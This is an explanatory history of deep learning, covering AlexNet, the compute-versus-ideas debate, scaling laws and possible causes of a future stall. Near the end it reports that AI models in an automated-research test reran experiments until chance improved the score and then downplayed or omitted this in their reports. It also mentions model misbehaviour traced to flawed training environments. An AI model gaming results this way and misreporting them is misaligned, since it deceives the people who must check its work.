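1. It took in a square of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel.
2. The first layer looked for 96 different features, each in patches of 11 by 11 pixels across the picture.
3. Four more convolutional layers combined these into more complex features. After three of the five convolutional layers, the network kept only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which made the exact position of a feature matter less.
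4. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units combined features from the whole picture.
5. The last layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

AlexNet had 650,000 units and about 6,000 times as many weights as the zip-code network. Its five convolutional layers held only about 4 percent of the weights because they reused the same weights across the image. The first layer learned to detect patches of colour and edges at different angles without being programmed to.

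The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580 graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the units on each of two cards. The cards exchanged results only at certain layers. In every run, the first-layer features on one card mostly responded to colour, while those on the other mostly did not.

To get more training examples from each picture, the team stored it at 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random 224-by-224 sections and their mirror images. This gave 2,048 versions of each picture, though they were very similar. The team also varied the colours slightly to imitate changes in lighting.

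The network trained on 128 pictures at a time, with a momentum of 0.9, the value Rumelhart and colleagues had used in 1986. Whenever the error on a separate set of pictures stopped falling, the researchers manually cut the step size by a factor of ten. They did this three times during training, which took about 90 passes through the training pictures.

| Entry or network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
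| Average of five networks | 16.4% |
| Average of seven networks, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |
| Runner-up | 26.2% |

Accounts of the contest give AlexNet's error as either 15.3 or 16.4 percent. The winning result was 15.3 percent, but it involved training on about 15 million pictures from the full ImageNet collection. The 16.4 percent result came from training only on the contest's own pictures, so it is the fairer comparison with the runner-up. A single network would still have won by eight percentage points.

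The runner-up's error was slightly higher than the previous year's winning error. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) notes that some categories changed between those years, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Still, they suggest the older approach was no longer improving quickly.

### How quickly the field moved

By 2014, nearly all the entries were deep networks, and the winner's error rate had dropped to 6.7 percent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an error rate of 3.57 percent for the 2015 winner, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person. The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017, when the winner's error rate was 2.25 percent.

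Companies adopted deep networks just as quickly. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in March 2013, and within a few years Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were also using deep networks widely.

The change was less sudden outside computer vision. In 2012, researchers from four leading speech-recognition groups, including Hinton's, published an article in favour of deep networks, based on work that began before the contest. A network had also beaten all its rivals on a standard test of language modelling in 2010. Even in computer vision, Schmidhuber's group had won a contest for recognising traffic signs in 2011. Sevilla and colleagues therefore date the start of the deep-learning era to about 2010, although they consider 2012 also reasonable. AlexNet had a greater effect than these earlier successes partly because it won on a large, well-known test that supporters of the older methods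 already accepted.

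## Which of the changes mattered most

Between 1989 and 2012, computers got faster, datasets got larger and training methods got better at the same time, so the order of events can't show which change mattered most. Some people who took part say that networks lacked computing power and data, others that researchers lacked the right ideas, and others that institutions backed the wrong approach.

### Three explanations and who holds them

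The best-known argument for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In his account, research projects are short, so researchers plan as if computers will stay the same and build in their own understanding of the problem. This helps at first, until computers get faster and a simpler method overtakes theirs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He chose cases that fit his argument, and he concedes that vision networks still build in convolution, a human idea about pictures.

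Hinton now holds much the same view. He told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that after 1986 his group thought they had solved everything, and that they were right: "It's just we needed more data and more compute." He gave less credit to better units, better protection against overfitting and the transformer.

For a long time, though, Hinton thought that ideas were missing. In a 2019 interview that VoiceTube transcribed, he recalled blaming the algorithms, especially their reliance on labelled examples. In an undated talk, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, he argued that vision systems would probably need about a trillion weights, so they would have to learn their features from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet then learned its features from labelled pictures. Hinton's change of mind deserves some weight because it went against years of his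 own research, but it is still a judgement in hindsight.

Olazaran's account of the 1960s is the fullest version of the institutional explanation, and Hinton's memories of Britain partly support it. In a 2024 interview with Vassilis Galanos, Hinton said that when he came to Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972, his supervisor was giving up neural networks for symbolic AI, and almost everyone else there told him that Minsky and Papert had proved networks to be nonsense. But he also recalled that Britain had hardly any faculty jobs for anyone in AI after the Lighthill report, a critical 1973 review of British AI. The shortage hurt symbolic researchers too, so his difficulties weren't all due to favouritism towards symbolic AI.

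### An old method on fast chips

In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of computing power alone when they trained plain networks on the MNIST digits without convolution, pretraining or even momentum.

| Hidden layers | Units in each layer | Weights | Hours on a GPU | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000, 500 | 1.3 million | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 3.3 million | 44.2 | 0.46% |
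| 4 | 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 6.7 million | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | 12.1 million | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 1,000 in each | 8.9 million | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The GPU used in "Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor of the time. The paper estimates that processors were at least another 20 times slower when people first tried such networks on MNIST in the 1990s. At that speed, the best network would have taken more than ten years to train and the smallest more than two, so even researchers who believed in neural networks could not have run the experiment then.

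The training data changed along with the speed. The researchers distorted the images afresh before each pass, so the network rarely saw the same picture twice, which in effect gave it more data. The distortions also reflected some human knowledge, because the researchers rotated 1s and 7s by at most 7.5 degrees, and other digits by up to 15, to keep 1s and 7s from looking alike.

Cireşan and colleagues report no run without distortions, but the 2003 experiments of Simard, Steinkraus and Platt help to separate the effects of extra data and extra computation. Adding distorted copies of the training images cut the error of their network with one hidden layer from 1.6 to 0.7 percent. Cireşan and colleagues reached 0.35 percent with more layers, far more computation and a wider range of distortions. On this task, then, extra data and extra computation each roughly halved the error.

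Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". That seems right for plain networks. But the simple convolutional network of 2003 had already reached 0.4 percent error without a GPU, so a design suited to images could replace most of the extra computation.

### The 1989 network with the methods of 2022

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 zip-code network and tested later improvements on it. The original images seem to be lost, so he used the same number of MNIST digits, shrunk to the same size. Training originally took three days, but his laptop finished it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast, without using its graphics processor.

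His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern methods one or two at a time, each on top of the last:

| Version | Passes through the data | Test digits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Error measure designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
| Newer form of gradient descent, with a penalty on large weights | 23 | 72 |
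| Copies shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 32 |
| 1989 methods with 50,000 training digits | 100 | 54 |
| All the modern methods with 50,000 training digits | Not given | 24 |

Modern methods cut the errors by about 60 percent, while nearly seven times as much data cut them by about a third. But part of the methods' advantage also came from more data, because their largest single improvement, from 72 errors to 43, came from the shifted copies, which are an easy way to make more data. The methods also needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. That was slow but possible, so researchers in 1989 could have had a much better digit reader if they had known what to try.

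These numbers are small, so a difference of five or ten digits may be luck. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, a set of course materials, lets students repeat the experiment.

Karpathy soon ran out of useful methods to add. Several of the best-known later inventions help mainly in much larger networks. A miniature transformer for images that he built with about as many weights as the 1989 network did worse than the convolutional design, so someone who had invented the transformer in 1989 and tested it on zip codes might well have abandoned it.

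### Replacing design with data

Convolution assumes from the start that a feature looks the same wherever it appears, while a plain network has to learn this from examples. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) measured how far a very large number of examples can make up for the missing assumption. They trained a plain network on four sets of pictures, with and without first training it on 12 million other labelled pictures from ImageNet. They compared it with ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network.

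| Test pictures | Plain network, no extra pictures | Same size, 12 million extra pictures | ResNet18, no extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 75.4% right | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 50.4% | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 31.2% | 62.7% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 31.7% | 38.7% | 69.7% |

The extra pictures made up for most or all of the missing design on the easier sets, but for very little of it on ImageNet. Doubling the plain network's depth raised its ImageNet score only to 43.3 percent. Part of the gap with ResNet18 comes from resolution, because the plain network received pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels while ResNet18 received them at full size. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that plain networks also have trouble distinguishing similar categories.

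These results support a weaker version of Sutton's argument. Data and computation can replace good design, but only in very large amounts. A plain network trained on about a million pictures with two graphics cards would not have won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Even the "plain" network of 2023 used some newer ideas, including connections that skip layers and a step that keeps signals at a steady size.

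### Dividing up progress since 2012

Other researchers have tried to measure how much progress comes from computing power, usually by calculating how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. By one 2020 estimate, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that the computation used in notable training runs grew 4.1-fold a year, or about 19,000-fold over seven years.

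For language models, Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the computation needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Developers increased computation by a factor of about ten million over roughly the same period. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, computing power accounts for about three-fifths of the combined gain. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found a similar split by measuring how long people took to finish consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with the help of language models. It attributes 56 percent of the time saved to more training computation and 44 percent to everything else.

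In both estimates, the share credited to algorithms is what remains after accounting for growth in computation, so it can also include the effects of better data or, in the productivity study, of users learning to work with the models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various inventions and compared the computation needed to reach the same error. Together, the inventions, including the change from LSTM networks to transformers, reduced that computation by a factor of 7.9, far less than 22,000. Even multiplying their separate savings gives only 21.7, which is still more than the combined saving, so their benefits partly overlapped.

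The researchers found a likely explanation when they varied the amount of computation. At an easy target the transformer needed about an eighth of the computation of the LSTM, and at a harder one about a twenty-ninth. This happens when the error of the new design falls more steeply as computation C increases. If the old error falls in proportion to C^−a and the new one to C^−b, the saving grows in proportion to

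C^(1 − a/b)

If a is three-quarters of b, the saving grows as the fourth root of C, so 10,000 times as much computation makes the saving from the same invention ten times as large.

Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, their measurements give a 3,360-fold total saving in computation. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that saving comes from two changes: the transformer, and a 2022 correction to how developers should divide computation between a larger network and more text. The difference in efficiency between an early transformer and a modern one hardly depended on scale.

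Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure extrapolates to more than 100,000 times that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the savings may depend on scale because researchers were building large networks and so found methods that suit them. With computation fixed, they might have found other methods. Records of released models can't yet show whether the savings depend on scale, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) had too few suitable models to test this.

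Better data may account for much of the progress that these studies attribute to algorithms. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he thinks true algorithmic advances have recently begun to contribute more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested the idea by combining each year's training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer methods by a factor of 3.7.

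Patel and Han warn against concluding that the methods hardly mattered. Small networks gain more than large ones from carefully chosen text. They also think the newer methods mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, which a comparison at a fixed scale can't capture. Better starting weights and rectified linear units likewise made it possible to train a network as large as AlexNet.

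*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that all imply the computation needed halves every six to eight months. These estimates may not confirm each other, because two are about training a model and the third is about running one.

Giving "ideas" or "computing power" a single percentage of the credit is therefore rather misleading. If an invention reduces the computation needed by a factor of 8 at one scale and by a factor of hundreds at another, its share of the credit depends on how much computation people had when they used it. It is more useful to take each stall separately and ask what would have happened if one missing part had been available.

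### Could the 1960s have used backpropagation?

The mathematics of backpropagation could have been worked out in the 1960s, and control engineers already knew most of it. How far would Rosenblatt's group have got if it had worked out backpropagation in 1964?

Yuxi Liu raised this question in an online discussion and took TD-Gammon, the backgammon program of 1992, as the test case. Training it took about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP. Liu assumed that a speed of a million FLOP per second cost one dollar in 1970, and concluded that $10,000 of hardware could have done the job in about a day. The price can't be right. (Nor does the answer follow from it, since $10,000 would then have bought enough speed to finish in about half an hour.)

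Control Data Corporation made the fastest computers of the 1960s. It delivered the first CDC 6600 in 1964. A sign on one of these machines, reproduced in the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600 CPU cabinet (1 of 4)*, lists a speed of 3 million instructions per second and a price of $7 million. Its successor, the CDC 7600 of 1969, ran 36 million operations per second and cost $5.1 million, according to the museum's *7600 supercomputer section*. A dollar therefore bought about seven operations per second in 1969. At that price, training TD-Gammon on $10,000 worth of computing power would have taken nine years.

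A whole machine would have been much faster. A computer also has to fetch numbers and store results, so suppose that each FLOP takes three instructions. The 6600 then manages a million FLOP per second, and TD-Gammon takes 2 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁶ = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 230 days. The same assumption gives these times for other networks, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training computation:

| Network | Training computation (FLOP) | CDC 6600 (1964) | CDC 7600 (1969) |
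|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in the 1986 *Nature* article | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| NETtalk | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 8 hours | 40 minutes |
| Zip-code network | 1.5 × 10¹² | 17 days | 35 hours |
| TD-Gammon | 2 × 10¹³ | 230 days | 19 days |
| AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 15,000 years | 1,200 years |

These times could be several times too high or too low. The museum's *CDC 6600 operator console and quadrant* lists a speed of 10 million FLOP per second and a price of $10 million. That speed is probably a theoretical maximum, because it would require a result at every tick of the machine's 10-megahertz clock. Even at that speed, TD-Gammon would have taken 23 days.

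The cost would have been a greater obstacle than the time. Spread over five years, the price of a $7 million 6600 comes to about $3,800 a day, before staff and electricity. At that rate, NETtalk would have cost about $1,200, the zip-code network $67,000 and TD-Gammon nearly $900,000. The Office of Naval Research, which by one official's account had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, could have paid for 10 to 13 days. Researchers also have to try different step sizes and starting weights, and at TD-Gammon's 230 days an attempt, they would not have tried many.

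Memory was less of a problem on the largest machines. The 6600 could hold 131,072 numbers, easily enough for TD-Gammon's weights, which numbered about 8,000. Most of the zip-code pictures would have had to stay on tape, though, and AlexNet had about 100 times as many weights as the 7600 could hold. But most researchers had nothing like these machines. Hinton told Galanos that in 1972 about 40 people shared Edinburgh's computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory. TD-Gammon's weights would have filled half of that at four bytes each.

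A computer engineer who replied to Liu thought the comparison was too generous. Early computers were affordable because they sent all their work through one small arithmetic unit. Symbolic programs suit such a machine because they can run the same few instructions over and over. A network uses every weight for every answer, so it needs either a lot of time or a lot of expensive hardware.

Liu suggested building special hardware instead, as the MINOS group had done with magnetic cores. If 10,000 weights could each change 10,000 times a second, TD-Gammon would train in a little over two days. But the perceptron rule only moves weights up or down by a fixed step, while backpropagation multiplies each signal by an error that keeps changing. Backpropagation would have required far more complicated circuits at every weight, or shared circuits that would have lost most of the speed.

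With backpropagation, researchers in the 1960s could therefore have built networks that solved exclusive-or and symmetry, the family-tree network and, with one night on the world's best computer, a network that learned to pronounce English. These demonstrations would have refuted Minsky and Papert's guess about multilayer networks before they published it, but would not have led to deep learning. The most likely result is something like the 1986 boom, twenty years earlier and followed by a much longer wait.

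### How much institutions could have changed

In the 1960s, access to a large computer depended largely on ARPA funding. This mattered less than it seems while nobody was using backpropagation, but it would have mattered a great deal if someone had found the method.

By 2012 access to computation was no longer an obstacle. Hinton told Mitchell that he bought the two graphics cards for AlexNet and that Krizhevsky ran them in his bedroom. A group without much institutional support could afford enough computation to beat every established vision laboratory, though the group also needed a dataset that had taken others years to build.

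Hinton also recalled that LeCun had realized a network could win the ImageNet contest and had tried to interest his students and postdocs in the idea, but they all declined. If one of them had agreed, a different network might be famous today, though it would probably date from about the same year. More than one group was in a position to succeed once the hardware and the images existed.

The hostility of the 1990s still slowed the field. According to Hinton, people believed for years that networks got trapped in local minima, but nobody checked whether a trained network's error really rose in every direction. That experiment didn't need a supercomputer. More researchers and fewer assumptions might also have produced rectified units, better starting weights and dropout sooner, since inventing them didn't require new hardware. Karpathy's rerun suggests these techniques would have cut a digit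 reader's errors by more than half. They would not have been enough to produce AlexNet, which also needed far faster hardware and the pictures in ImageNet.

The stall of the 1990s was mainly due to a lack of computing power and data. Better training methods were the next most important change because they made it possible to use both. In the 1960s, the lack of a training method mattered most, since even an unlimited budget could not have made up for it. Institutions probably changed the dates by some years in each case, but more funding in 1995 could not have provided the graphics cards of 2012.

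## What could cause a third stall

Deep learning would stall as neural networks did before if investors withdrew or another method displaced it. The perceptron groups lost money and researchers to symbolic AI, and the networks of the 1990s lost standing to support vector machines. Slower progress alone would not be a stall. Passenger jets have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s, and airlines still buy them. But slower progress can lead investors to withdraw or researchers to change methods. Charles Rosen's group at SRI gave up neural networks partly because each small advance had become harder than the last.

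### Scaling laws

Developers can now use scaling laws to estimate how much harder the next advance will be. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a network's error to its size, data and training computation. For language models, the error is usually measured in pretraining, when the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text.

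*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate", so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss is the average error over a whole test text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

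In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term with N is the loss added by a network that is too small, and the term with D is the loss added by too little text. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, because each token needs roughly two operations per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

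| Weights | Tokens of text | Training computation (FLOP) | Cost of chips | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | $170 | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | $17,000 | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $170 million | 1.80 | 16.5% |
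| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | $17 billion | 1.75 | 17.4% |

The costs are based on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor from 2022. They exclude staff and failed experiments.

Each row takes a hundred times as much computation as the one above it. The loss falls by 0.45, then 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06, so each hundredfold increase lowers it about half as much as the one before. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and got somewhat different constants, including a floor of 1.82, but the same general pattern.

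Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, not a sign that it has stopped working. A small drop in loss can also matter a great deal. The answer to a long calculation may be only one token in a thousand, but a model must do the calculation to predict it reliably.

Nobody had such measurements for large networks in 1988. DARPA bet on these networks while admitting that theory did not support the bet. The nearest thing to a scaling law, Tesauro and Janssens' measurements of networks learning parity, was evidence against the bet. OpenAI, by contrast, forecast the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

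Scaling laws still leave out much of what an investor would want to know. They don't guarantee that the curve continues beyond the measured range, and they don't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, let alone what customers will pay for them. They also cover only pretraining, an omission that mattered a lot between 2023 and 2025.

### A plateau that did not become a stall

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which it had kept secret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by only 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, the typical probability of the right token grows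 by about 2% a year.

GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pachocki told reporters in April 2026 that the previous two years had been "surprisingly slow".

Yet OpenAI's models became much more capable in those years, mainly through reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had about equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures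 from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

Deep learning was still advancing in 2025, though someone who watched only the loss could have concluded that it had stalled. Several commentators had said in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall. They were roughly right about pretraining at OpenAI but wrong about the field, because researchers had a second way to turn computation into better models. The perceptron groups had no such alternative when they ran out of ideas for training two layers.

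Since February 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast as before. One possible reason is that AI now does part of the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests a less dramatic reason: OpenAI built up unused ideas and computing power while it failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then used them all at once when it solved the problem.

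Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The test sample is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. That change could make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it came almost two years before the break. The backlog explanation fits the dates better. If it is correct, the rapid improvement may end once OpenAI has caught up, and a return to slower progress would not indicate a problem with the method.

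### Computing power and electricity

Training computation grew about a billionfold between AlexNet and the largest models of 2025. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, except the last.

| Model | Year | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Most of Anthropic's Claude models | 2026 | Less than 10²⁶ |

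The last figure comes from Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, whom the Chinese outlet 机器之心 cites in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish added that many of these models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that some advanced the state of the art.

If training computation had grown 4.1-fold a year from GPT-4's level, the rate that Sevilla and Roldán found for notable models, a leading model of September 2026 would have used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Most Claude models used less than a thirtieth of that. These figures cover single training runs and exclude the many experiments behind them, so Anthropic's total use of computation may have grown much faster. Still, Anthropic, a leading developer, kept improving its models without making each run as large as the trend implied. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore hurt progress less than the history since 2012 suggests.

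Such a limit must come eventually. The $17 billion run in the scaling table would need about 3.5 million H100 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 4.9 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the real demand would be lower, and developers can spread it over several sites.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and that electricity and chip production would be the tightest limits. Chip production could also be disrupted suddenly, because most advanced AI chips come from one company's factories in Taiwan.

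Slow hardware was a main cause of the stall in the 1990s, so this is the closest match to an earlier obstacle. In 1995 networks lacked the computation to beat simpler methods at most tasks, but if growth in computation stopped today, they would remain ahead of those methods in language, images and speech. The trained models would also keep working. A model with a trillion weights needs about two trillion operations to process each token, so the training computation listed in the scaling table would be enough to produce 60 trillion tokens of output.

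### Limits that developers choose

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal that each laboratory commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to relying on loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, knows the measure well because he and McCandlish helped popularise scaling laws in 2020. A limit on loss does not account for gains from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan also thinks a developer could evade the limit with almost no sacrifice by training in a way that worsens the loss without weakening the model. The limit might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which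 Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

OpenAI's models improved a great deal from 2023 to 2025 while their loss barely moved, which supports the first objection. A limit on loss alone might not slow progress much. A broader agreement could, but it would differ from the causes of the earlier stalls, because nobody in 1969 or 1995 held back neural networks for fear that they were too capable. Such an agreement would also leave existing models in use.

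### Text and other training data

The largest run in the scaling table needs 200 trillion tokens of text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, give or take a factor of three, and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can reuse text, but Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that while up to four passes through the same text were nearly as good as new text, further passes helped much less.

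Together these estimates imply a supply of text equivalent to about 1,200 trillion tokens. That is enough for the run in the last row of the table but not for the next one, which would need 2,000 trillion. At the same prices, that run would cost $1.7 trillion, so money would probably run out before text did.

Text written by models could add to the supply, but Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on other models' output gradually lose the rarer features of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that year that this mostly doesn't happen if developers keep the human text and add the generated text to it.

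Reinforcement learning avoids part of the shortage because the model produces its own examples. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way, using games whose winner was determined by the rules. A program can similarly check a proof or run a piece of code. Even where checking is possible, building reliable training environments takes work. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments of this kind and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents in which its models misbehaved.

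The results of many tasks can't be checked quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from METR's November 2026 tests that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new ways of testing AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

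A shortage of text would resemble the 1990s, when labelled datasets were too small. ImageNet ended that shortage for pictures because people can check a picture's label at a glance. Judging a research plan is slower and more expensive, and the plan's real value may take years to emerge. This problem loosely resembles that of the 1960s, when researchers did not know what a network's hidden units should output, though people can eventually judge a plan. If the problem persists, models will keep improving in mathematics and programming but lag in work that depends on judgment.

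### Dependence on investors

The perceptron groups depended on a few military sponsors, while today's developers depend largely on private investors, who can lose confidence quickly. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell by 5.5 percent, and chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. But Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public that autumn was a great success, and more than a billion people use AI, so revenue from customers, which Rosenblatt did not have, could pay for part of the work even if investors withdrew.

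A collapse in investment would resemble the stall of the 1960s more than that of the 1990s, when commercial use of networks was growing. It could do more damage than the earlier stalls because a training run can now cost $170 million, which only a rich company or a government can afford, whereas AlexNet needed only two graphics cards.

A third stall would also leave far more behind than the first did. The Mark I was a single machine, while thousands of people already have copies of models with published weights. The data centres would still stand, and their owners would probably rent them out cheaply. A university could repeat the $17,000 run in the scaling table, which uses about as much computation as training AlexNet 25,000 times. Research on new training methods could therefore continue during a crash, as it did in Toronto, Montreal and Lugano in the 2000s, but with much better equipment.

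### The case that the methods are limited

Some of the best-known critics of language models helped to create the field. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on a different approach. He argues that text contains only a small part of what a child or an animal learns by seeing and acting. He has also long argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If every token has a chance e of sending the answer off course, the chance of n tokens in a row without such a mistake is

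(1 − e)^n

With one fatal mistake per thousand tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would succeed only about once in 22,000 attempts.

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say and don't learn what happens when they act. In his view, they have no real goal and stop learning once training ends. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them. This fits his earlier warning against building human knowledge into machines, because he counts human text as such knowledge.

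The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that networks generalise unreliably beyond their training examples and need explicit symbols. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an article on his site, argues that a system that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time is very useful to a programmer who checks every result, but a company that sends the output straight to its customers needs a success rate of between 95 and 99.9 percent.

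LeCun's formula assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and go back, but present models do this routinely. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and solved the famous Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Such long proofs would be practically impossible if models couldn't recover from mistakes. But mathematicians can use a proof checker to catch mistakes, and few other kinds of work have a check as strict.

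The current evidence for a limit comes mostly from work that is hard to check and from some tasks that people find very easy.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether models could invent a training method. They gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each. The models had to match a recent human method they had never seen, which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Sol reached 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

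Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then played this down in their reports or left it out. Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still fell short of it. The 15 percent comes from a single task, so it is not a general measure of how far AI is from doing research. The misleading reports are more worrying, because a person has to check everything produced by a model that writes them.

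Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the same site, criticizes most tests of automated research for using narrow tasks with clear scores, the kind that suits reinforcement learning.

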